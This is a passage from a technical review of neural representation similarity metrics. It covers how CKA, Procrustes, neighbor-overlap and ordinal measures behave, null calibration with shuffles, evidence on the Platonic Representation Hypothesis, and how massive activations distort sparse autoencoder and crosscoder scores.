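$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}, \qquad \text{Procrustes similarity} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}}$$

Suppose the first of 100 components holds half the variance and the others split the rest equally. Deleting the other 99 lowers Procrustes similarity to 0.71 but CKA only to 0.995.

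PWCCA responds early, but it did poorly on another test by Ding and colleagues. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Procrustes distance did reasonably well on both tests, which is a reason to report it alongside CKA.

### Comparing the order of distances

Metrics that use only the order of distances limit the influence of extreme values. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes two. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the fraction of triplets for which both models agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) is the fraction of quadruplets for which they agree on whether A is closer to B than C is to D. Both indices are about 0.5 for unrelated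 models.

In June 2026, they tested how well these and older metrics withstand outliers. They took 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions, moved 2% of them increasingly far in random directions, and compared the result with the original. They did the same with 10,000 activation vectors from an image model. In both tests, CKA, mutual nearest neighbors, and CKNNA (a version of CKA restricted to shared neighbors) eventually fell to nearly 0, even though 98% of the points were unchanged. SVCCA and PWCCA declined noticeably but less, while TSI and QSI remained high.

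The failure of a neighbor metric is surprising because moving 20 points should affect few neighbor lists. Soares and colleagues attribute it to finding neighbors by dot product. A dot product grows with the length of both vectors, so a distant outlier can have a larger dot product with an ordinary point than any other ordinary point has. Of 20 outliers in random directions, about 10 have a positive dot product with a given point. If the metric uses ten neighbors, these outliers can replace all the real ones.

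With Euclidean distance, a distant outlier is not a close neighbor of any other point. The only neighbor lists that change are the outliers' own and those that previously contained an outlier, so the overlap should stay around 0.96. Scaling every vector to length 1 also prevents an outlier's length from making it a neighbor of other points. The experiment therefore shows a problem with one way of computing mutual nearest neighbors. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because TSI and QSI used Euclidean distance.

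But TSI and QSI have a guarantee that holds for any distance function. If 980 of 1,000 points are unchanged, the share of triplets made up entirely of unchanged points is

$$\frac{980 \cdot 979 \cdot 978}{1000 \cdot 999 \cdot 998} \approx 0.94$$

so TSI can't fall below 0.94, however far the others move. For QSI the limit is 0.92. The same guarantee makes both metrics insensitive to rare differences. Two models that treat 2% of inputs in entirely different ways would still score at least 0.94 if they agreed on the rest.

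Ordinal metrics also miss some changes. For four inputs at positions 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002 on a line, moving the last to 1,001 leaves TSI at 1, because the order of the other inputs by distance from each input stays the same. QSI falls to 1/3, because the last two inputs are no longer farther apart than the first two. CKA would hardly change, since the gap between the two pairs dominates all the inner products.

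### How a stretch of all distances affects the score

Two models can agree on the order of all distances and still have a low CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyzed this in October 2026. They describe the second model's squared distances as a stretched version of the first model's, $\phi(D)$, plus random disagreement with variance $\sigma^2$. The function $\phi$ is increasing, so a larger distance always remains larger. When both effects are small,

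$$1 - \text{CKA} \approx \big[1 - \text{CKA}(D, \phi(D))\big] + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

where $\varsigma$ measures the spread of the stretched distances after centering. The first term is the loss from stretching alone. Mutual nearest neighbors has no such term, because an increasing function can't change which inputs are closest. Ranked RSA, TSI and QSI don't have one either.

Two models can have identical neighbor lists and still have a low CKA. Suppose 1,000 inputs vary evenly along ten directions in one model, and the other model makes all distances between inputs almost equal while keeping their order. The neighbor lists are the same, but the second model's inputs spread over 999 directions, so CKA is √(10/999), or about 0.10.

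Training can produce a stretch of this kind, at least in theory. Shi and colleagues studied idealized models that learn which inputs tend to occur together. They proved that two different training objectives lead to squared distances $D$ in one model and

$$g(D) = 2\big(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\big)$$

in the other, where $t$ is a setting of the training objective. With $t = 0.1$, squared distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 become 1.26, 1.99 and 2.00. Both models have learned the same relation between inputs, but the second one hardly distinguishes moderate distances from large ones. As the training data grow, agreement on neighbors becomes perfect while CKA stays below 1.

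The theorems are proven, but their importance for language models is uncertain. Several of their predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet their assumptions. Whether a metric should ignore stretching is also debatable. Rotating and rescaling a transformer's residual stream can't produce a general stretch, so a stretch may reflect a real difference in what the later blocks receive.

When $k$ is fixed, neighbor overlap compares a smaller fraction of the inputs as the dataset grows. With $k = 10$, it compares the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but only the closest 0.001% of a million. Shi and colleagues argue that this shrinking fraction explains at least part of the drop in overlap that others observed on larger datasets. In their own tests, overlap stayed nearly stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Overlap scores from two studies that use ten neighbors are therefore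 not comparable if the datasets differ greatly in size.

### Do the scores track behavior?

Researchers can change CKA a great deal with little change in what a network does. Davari and colleagues trained an image classifier further to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while preserving its outputs. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all layers, and to 85.4% when they reduced it. They also made the map of CKA values look like a sword or a Christmas tree. In one modified network, the training had moved part of a single class far from the rest, which is consistent with their theorem.

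*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar outcome for language models. Training them toward a low CKA worked, but their outputs and the gradients of their prediction loss remained very similar.

Similarity can also rise while performance falls. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to imitate the internal activations of Qwen3-4B. The smaller model's MATH-500 score rose from 25.4% to 46.2% within ten training steps, then fell to 11.3%. During the fall, the cosine similarity between the two models' paired layers rose from 0.97 to 0.98. This rise is less surprising than it would be for an independent measure, because training directly optimized the similarity. Massive activations don't explain the collapse, since the final score was even lower, at 5.6%, when the affected coordinates were left out of the training objective.

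These experiments all used models trained to reach a particular similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang instead compared 14 ordinary instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems from four benchmarks. They used the activations at the last token of each problem and divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models agree on how to represent a problem but not on how to reason about it.

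The drop exceeds 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models, but the evidence that the models reason differently is itself a CKA score. Usama and Chang centered the activations but don't describe removing high-variance coordinates, so a few coordinates that differ between models in late layers could account for part of the drop.

Their comparisons with the models' answers are more direct evidence about behavior. CKA was higher on problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on those that at least ten solved (0.830). Mutual nearest neighbors showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584), so the result doesn't depend on CKA alone. CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). This last difference is hard to interpret because the number of problems in each group varies and CKA tends to be higher with fewer inputs.

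The difference in CKA between hard and easy problems varies by benchmark. Hard problems had higher CKA by 0.110 in science questions, 0.084 in questions about common misconceptions and 0.007 in everyday situations, but easy problems had higher CKA by 0.122 in mathematics. The simple average of the four differences is only 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all problems are pooled. Much of the pooled difference may therefore come from hard and easy problems having different mixes of benchmarks. If two models both separate mathematics problems from science questions, CKA can be high even if they don't agree at all on individual problems, as it was for Davari and colleagues' distant clouds.

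Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because few methods lead to a correct answer, so successful models have to work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and haven't tested it. On these benchmarks, a higher CKA is sometimes associated with success and sometimes with failure. Even models with random weights, which can't solve the problems, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models.

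## How similar would two unrelated models look?

Two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, have a CKA of about 0.80. Two models with that score could therefore be closely similar or unrelated. A similarity score should be reported with a chance level, which is the score to expect if the two models' activations were unrelated.

Shuffling the rows of one model's activation matrix is a cleaner test of how similar two unrelated models would look than using models with random weights, such as those that Usama and Chang compared. Shuffling keeps each model's own activations and removes only the correspondence between them. Two random networks that process the same texts can both preserve resemblances between the texts, such as shared words, so they don't show how similar unrelated models would look.

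### Width and the number of inputs

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, work out how the chance level depends on the shape of the matrices. They assume that the matrices are independent, that the rows of each are independent of one another, and that every coordinate has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. The true covariance between a coordinate of $X$ and a coordinate of $Y$ is then 0. An estimate from $n$ inputs misses 0 slightly, and its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_X d_Y$ pairs of coordinates, so the misses add up:

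$$E\left\|\frac{X^\top Y}{n-1}\right\|_F^2 = \frac{d_X\,d_Y}{n-1}$$

This is the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant that cancels. If there are far more inputs than coordinates, the denominator is about $\sqrt{d_X d_Y}$, and the chance level for two models of width $d$ is roughly $d/n$.

For a width of 4,096 and 1,000 inputs, that gives 4.1, although CKA can't exceed 1. With so few inputs, estimation errors inflate the denominator too. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices that allows for this. For equal widths it simplifies to

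$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1} = \frac{4096}{5097} \approx 0.80$$

The expected mutual nearest-neighbor score for unrelated models doesn't depend on their width. An input's $k$ neighbors in $Y$ are a random selection from the other $n-1$ inputs, so each of its $k$ neighbors in $X$ is among them with probability $k/(n-1)$. The expected score is therefore also $k/(n-1)$, provided that the rows are independent and no distances tie.

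| Width | Inputs | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of mutual nearest neighbors, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so the CKA column overstates their chance level. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible shuffles, which needs no assumption about how the activations are distributed:

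$$E_{\text{shuffle}}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X\,\text{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

The participation ratio (PR) measures roughly how many directions a layer's activations use. Activations that spread evenly over 100 directions have a chance level of 0.10 with 1,000 inputs, whether the model's width is 512 or 4,096. Width matters only to the extent that wider models use more directions. In a study of three OpenLLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each model's highest layer PR was between 202 and 261. Two layers with a PR of 261 would have a chance level of 0.26 on the study's 1,024 inputs.

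### The best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. Even if no layers match, the highest of many chance scores tends to rise with their number. If chance scores have mean $\mu$ and vary by about $\sigma$, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs is at most

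$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant. In their simulations of unrelated models, the highest CKA rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128.

The number of layer pairs seems to have little effect on the chance score in trained models. Across 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, Shi and colleagues found that the highest shuffled CKA was on average only 0.00006 above the chance level of the layer pair with the highest chance level. With about 1,000 inputs, CKA hardly varies from one shuffle to the next, so comparing more layer pairs raises the maximum very little by luck alone. Chance levels differ far more between layers, because some layers use many more directions than others. A deeper model therefore gets a higher chance score mainly if one of its additional layers uses unusually many directions.

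### Null calibration step by step

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with one procedure, which works with any similarity metric:

1. Compute the summary that the study will report, such as the highest CKA over all layer pairs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, using the same new order for all its layers.
3. Recompute the same summary, including the search for the highest score.
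4. Repeat the shuffling at least 200 times.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and find the threshold $\tau$ that marks the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1. Scores below the threshold also become 0.
7. Report a p-value, where $K$ is the number of shuffles.

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right), \qquad p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled scores} \ge s\}}{K+1}$$

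Using the same order for all layers preserves the resemblance between a model's own layers, which affects how high the maximum can get by chance. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because that maximum still rose with depth in the simulations.

Rescaling also corrects scores for models that do share something. Suppose two models of width 4,096 would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. If their activations follow a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, they will score about 0.853 on 1,000 inputs, where the average chance score is 0.804. Rescaling gives (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.25. The actual rescaling uses a threshold slightly above the average chance score, so the calibrated score would be slightly below 0.25.

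The p-value is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Consecutive tokens from one text aren't interchangeable, because neighboring tokens tend to have similar activations. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve this dependence, for example by moving whole blocks. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of brain recordings, shifts one model's sequence of time windows relative to the other's, moving windows that fall off the end to the front. This keeps neighboring windows together, except where the end meets the start.

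### Debiased CKA

An older correction removes the main source of the bias directly. This source is the diagonal of each model's table of inner products, which contains every input's product with itself. These entries are always positive and can be very large in high dimensions, so two unrelated tables resemble each other along the diagonal. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and replaces the numerator and both parts of the denominator with an estimate that is correct on average:

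$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right]$$

$\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the two tables without their diagonals, and the last two terms do the centering. The score can be negative. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and columns with other random matrices with up to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while the debiased version stayed near zero.

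In simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Debiased CKA is therefore a good choice for a single pair of layers, and it needs no shuffling. Null calibration, however, also works with other metrics and provides a p-value for a maximum.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, so even "debiased" CKA has some bias. They also describe a second bias, which arises when the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population and which shuffling doesn't remove. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) addresses this second bias too. It matters mostly for brain recordings, since researchers can record every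 coordinate of a language model.

Xiong and colleagues study an alternative, the centered kernel distance, whose square does have an unbiased estimator. It measures the difference between the two tables without dividing by their sizes. This is a drawback for residual streams, because their overall scale is arbitrary.

### What happened to the evidence for convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. Gröger and colleagues repeated their test with 12 language models and 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned images. For each of the 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, they took the highest similarity score across all layers and correlated it with the language model's capability ranking.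 The Procrustes figures cover only 48 of these pairs.

| Metric | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance, by both CKA and nearest neighbors. But calibration removed much of the evidence that the models' overall geometry becomes more similar as they improve. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge only on which inputs are neighbors, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

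The result for debiased CKA is puzzling because this measure's chance level is already zero, so calibration should hardly affect it. When Shi and colleagues used the same estimator on a similar set of models, the correlation moved only from 0.37 to 0.36, and they could not explain the discrepancy. The correlation for ordinary CKA also fell much less in their data, from 0.50 to 0.40.

They also question how the maximum is calibrated. The layer pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, but it may not be the pair with the highest score. In most BLOOMZ models, the highest chance levels were in the first two layers, while the best matches were mostly near the end. A larger model can therefore get a lower calibrated score because of layers that did not produce its best match. The table shows the average rank correlation between CKA and language-model size within four families.

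| Family | Highest over layers, raw | Highest over layers, calibrated | Middle layer, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

CKA still rises with size in every family after calibration when the layer is fixed in advance. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results cover only three sizes each, so they are weak evidence of a trend in either direction. But they show that the choice between a fixed layer and a maximum can reverse the conclusion.

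The treatment of extreme values can also reverse the trend. Like Huh and colleagues, Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbors, even though they had subtracted the chance level in both cases.

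A similarity score can be far above chance and still be very low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured a neighbor overlap of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model on 1,024 inputs, about 14 times the chance level. With 15 million candidate neighbors, the overlap was 0.008, about 12,000 times the chance level of $k/n$, but the two models shared less than 1% of their neighbors.

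### Structure versus geometry

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) argued that comparing CKA with mutual nearest neighbors mixes up two differences. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, while mutual nearest neighbors is local and ignores distances. To separate the two, they added a global metric that also ignores distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length, and measured what fraction of links the two trees share. The fraction expected by chance is $2/n$, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

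After calibration, the tree overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods. However, their tree scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbors. Shi et al. suggest this is because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees were of this kind. The other shared links were usually more numerous than chance predicts, but no trend with model size has been established for them. The tree overlap is therefore weak evidence for global convergence.

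You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances as well. They gave each shared link or neighbor pair a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X - \log \tilde d_Y|}{\tau_d}\right)$$

where $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models after normalization and $\tau_d$ is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, the average score fell to 39.2% of its unweighted value for neighbors and 34.9% for trees. At 0.01, it fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. The last two figures are less striking than they look, because at that tolerance a length difference of 1% already reduces the weight to 0.37. Better evidence comes from the trend with model size, which also became flatter at both scales as the tolerance shrank. The models apparently converge more on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are.

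### A shared extreme token survives calibration

Shuffling changes which rows are paired but not the values in either matrix, so every spike remains and each principal component explains the same share of the variance. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, a spike of 1,000 on the same token gave two otherwise unrelated models a CKA of 0.9999. Almost every shuffle puts the two spikes in different rows, which lowers CKA to about 0.0002. The calibrated score is therefore still 0.9999, usually with the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles allow. Both models have an extreme value on that token, so the similarity isn't due to chance, but the score doesn't show whether the models are similar on the other 999 tokens.

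Debiased CKA happens to solve this case because it leaves out the diagonal of the table of products between tokens, and a single spike at right angles to everything else appears only there. It doesn't help if the matrix contains the first tokens of many texts. These tokens have nearly the same vector, so their products with one another are as large as the diagonal entries and remain in the table.

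Averaging activations over each text creates a less obvious version of the problem. If two models both have extreme activations on the first token, those activations weigh more in the average of a short text than of a long one. The models can then get a high calibrated CKA just because both separate short texts from long ones.

A control with random pairs reveals the distortion from an extreme token only when the token affects all pairs alike, as it did for Cárdenas Piepereit's word pairs. In the CKA examples, shuffled pairs score low, so the control makes the distortion look like a real match.

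Restricted shuffles can help if the researcher knows what causes the shared pattern. Exchanging first tokens only with other first tokens, or texts only with texts of the same length, keeps that pattern in the shuffled scores and raises the threshold. In the example with one spike, the threshold would rise to about 0.9999, leaving a range of only 0.0001 for everything else the models might share. Small differences between the models' spikes could then determine the result, so removing the extreme tokens from both matrices before calibrating is safer.

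## Do sparse autoencoders and crosscoders inherit the distortion?

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders both learn by minimizing squared error, so a direction that holds most of the variance dominates their training and their scores. A sparse autoencoder can explain 99.96% of the variance in a model's activations and still miss a third of the variance outside that direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained and scored

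A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the features' directions. With the biases left out, the version that Delisle and Tan mainly used is

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W(x - \mu))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + Dz$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation vector, and each column of $D$ is one feature's direction, with length 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values. Other versions have no fixed $k$, such as the one in Kumar (2026), *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, which instead penalizes the sum of the feature activations.

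The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{E\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0.01 means that the autoencoder explains 99% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each model, they recorded five million activation vectors at the middle layer, from Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. Each autoencoder had a feature count four times the model's width, with at most 64 features active per token. They trained each autoencoder for 20,000 steps, and for most models they trained several with different random seeds.

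### What 99.96% of variance explained leaves out

Each error vector $x - \hat{x}$ has one part along the first principal component and another part at right angles to it, so the squared lengths of the two parts add up. If $w$ is the first-component share, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The autoencoders rebuilt the first component almost perfectly. Errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is negligible and

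$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888, so the factor $1/(1-w)$ is about 893. The autoencoder leaves 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, and 893 times that is 33%, which matches the measured value. An autoencoder that rebuilt only the first component would still explain 99.89% of the total variance.

| Model | First-component share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside first component |
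|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Total variance explained is therefore a poor way to compare autoencoders across models. Qwen's autoencoder has the best score in the table, but it explains the smallest share of the variance outside the first component. The autoencoders did learn something about that remaining variance, since the best 64 principal components for each token would leave 47% unexplained in Qwen.

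### Why the most important features do not recur

Researchers often rank features by importance. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance as the rise in prediction loss when it is set to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature from a second training run. In GPT-2, 46.6% of all features were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones were.

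The cause is that a sparse autoencoder can build one large component in many ways. Suppose the activation vector is $a v$, where $v$ is the direction of the first component. A single feature along $v$ with activation $a$ rebuilds it exactly. So do two features at 60 degrees to $v$, each with activation $a$:

$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u, \qquad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}v - \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}u, \qquad a\,d_1 + a\,d_2 = a\,v$$

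The direction $u$ can be anything orthogonal to $v$. If another run uses a direction orthogonal to both $u$ and $v$, the two runs' features have a cosine similarity of only 0.25. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so it doesn't favor one solution over another.

These features also look more important than they are. Removing $d_1$ alone leaves an error of $0.87a$ along $u$, a direction in which the activation vector had no component. Removing both features leaves no error along $u$. A feature can get a high importance score because it cancels part of another feature.

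Delisle and Tan call such features tiles and found 38 to 106 of them per model, about 1% of the features in use. At most 2.6% of the tiles were shared. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen pointed partly along the first component. To test the explanation, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside the first component. In four strongly affected models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the rise in loss, as cancellation predicts.

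The size of the problem depends on how one measures importance. Replacing a feature's nonzero activations with other nonzero values, rather than with zero, raised the shared fraction of the top 50 features to 83% in GPT-2 but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. In GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the loss alone raised that fraction from 5.5% to 70%. The problem is also confined to the top of the ranking, since 60% of GPT-2's 300 most important features were shared.

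### Removing the component, excluding features and other repairs

The most thorough fix is to subtract the first component from the activations, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. Adding it back is necessary because replacing it with its average raises Qwen's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44. To avoid retraining, one can instead keep the existing autoencoder and exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the first component is at least 0.01, which removes 0.7 to 3.9% of the features in use.

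| Model | Shared, all features | Shared, top 50 | Top 50, component removed | Top 50, aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
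| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

Removing the component also improved reconstruction outside it, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models. In Qwen, replacing the real activations with the reconstruction added 44% less loss than before. But total explained variance is still misleading after the removal. Qwen's autoencoder then explains 99.98% of the total variance but leaves 21.8% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, so this second figure should be reported with or without the removal.

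A third repair adds a penalty $\beta\sum_j z_j$ on the size of the feature activations. In the 60-degree example, the two tiles have a total activation of $2a$, while a single aligned feature has only $a$. With $\beta = 0.3$, the shared fraction of GPT-2's top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and both sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. But the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and 72% of them were now shared, so the penalty did not replace the tiles with one aligned feature. The penalty is also sensitive to the training setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that limited the size of gradients, the same strength left almost no features active.

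The last option is whitening. In Qwen, with 64 coefficients in total, it reduced the error outside the first component by 39.4%, slightly more than the 37.6% from removing the component. But its total error was 2.4 times that of the standard autoencoder, so whitening would have ranked last by the usual score. Whitening barely helped in GPT-2 and made the results slightly worse in Gemma-2-2B.

The similar results in Qwen are less surprising given how the transformation worked. Delisle and Tan added a constant to every variance before dividing, to avoid amplifying noise. They set the constant to 0.01% of the first component's variance, which made it roughly 300 times the average variance of the other directions in Qwen. The transformation therefore treated most of those directions nearly alike and mainly shrank the first component.

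### Gemma and the mixed evidence on interpretability

The two Gemma models have the lowest first-component shares of the ten, and their most important features recur more often than their average features, but two related models aren't enough to show that the low share is the reason. A comparison within Pythia-1.4B is better evidence. At layer 12, where the share is 93%, only 8% of the top 50 features were shared. At the last layer, where the share is 11%, 96% were shared without any repair.

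Features that recur are not always easier to interpret. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature is active, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the component removed, the average score for Pythia-1.4B's 100 most important features rose from 0.551 to 0.732, and scores also rose for GPT-2, Qwen and the other Pythia models tested. But the score fell from 0.835 to 0.742 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.800 to 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B. Llama's tiles are active almost only on the start token, which is easy to describe, so its high original score may not reflect how interpretable its useful features are.

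Results on practical tests were also mixed. The repair changed the performance of classifiers that used 20 features by less than one percentage point on average. Another test measured how often editing five of the top 50 features switched a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When aligned features were excluded, it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 65% of the time under either ranking.

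### Published autoencoders

The scores of published autoencoders depend heavily on preprocessing. Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained fraction outside the first component by the total unexplained fraction, so a ratio near 1 means the total score is not misleading. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. OpenAI's autoencoders normalize each token's vector first. The GPT-2 autoencoder's ratio is 1.03 when scored on these normalized vectors and 10.9 when scored on the original activations.

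The Qwen Scope developers excluded tokens with extreme norms from training. Dropping the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms from the test lowered the ratio to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. Total variance explained rose from below zero to 76% for one autoencoder at layer 7, but fell from 77% to 67% for one at layer 18.

Text length alone can also change the score. A published Pythia-160M autoencoder explained 97.6% of the variance on texts of 128 tokens and 88.1% on texts of 2,049. Outside the first component, it explained slightly more of the variance on the long texts (82.2%) than on the short ones (80.6%). The total score fell because the extreme tokens contribute a smaller share of the variance in long texts.

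### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder learns one set of features for several models. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, write it as

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_m W_m h_m + b\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_m = D_m z$$

where $h_m$ is model $m$'s activation vector for a token and $\sigma$ keeps only a few features active. Each feature has one activation per token but a separate direction in each model. Training minimizes the models' squared errors added together. Researchers then judge whether a feature belongs to model A or B by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

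$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the feature is specific to A, and 0.5 means that the models share it.

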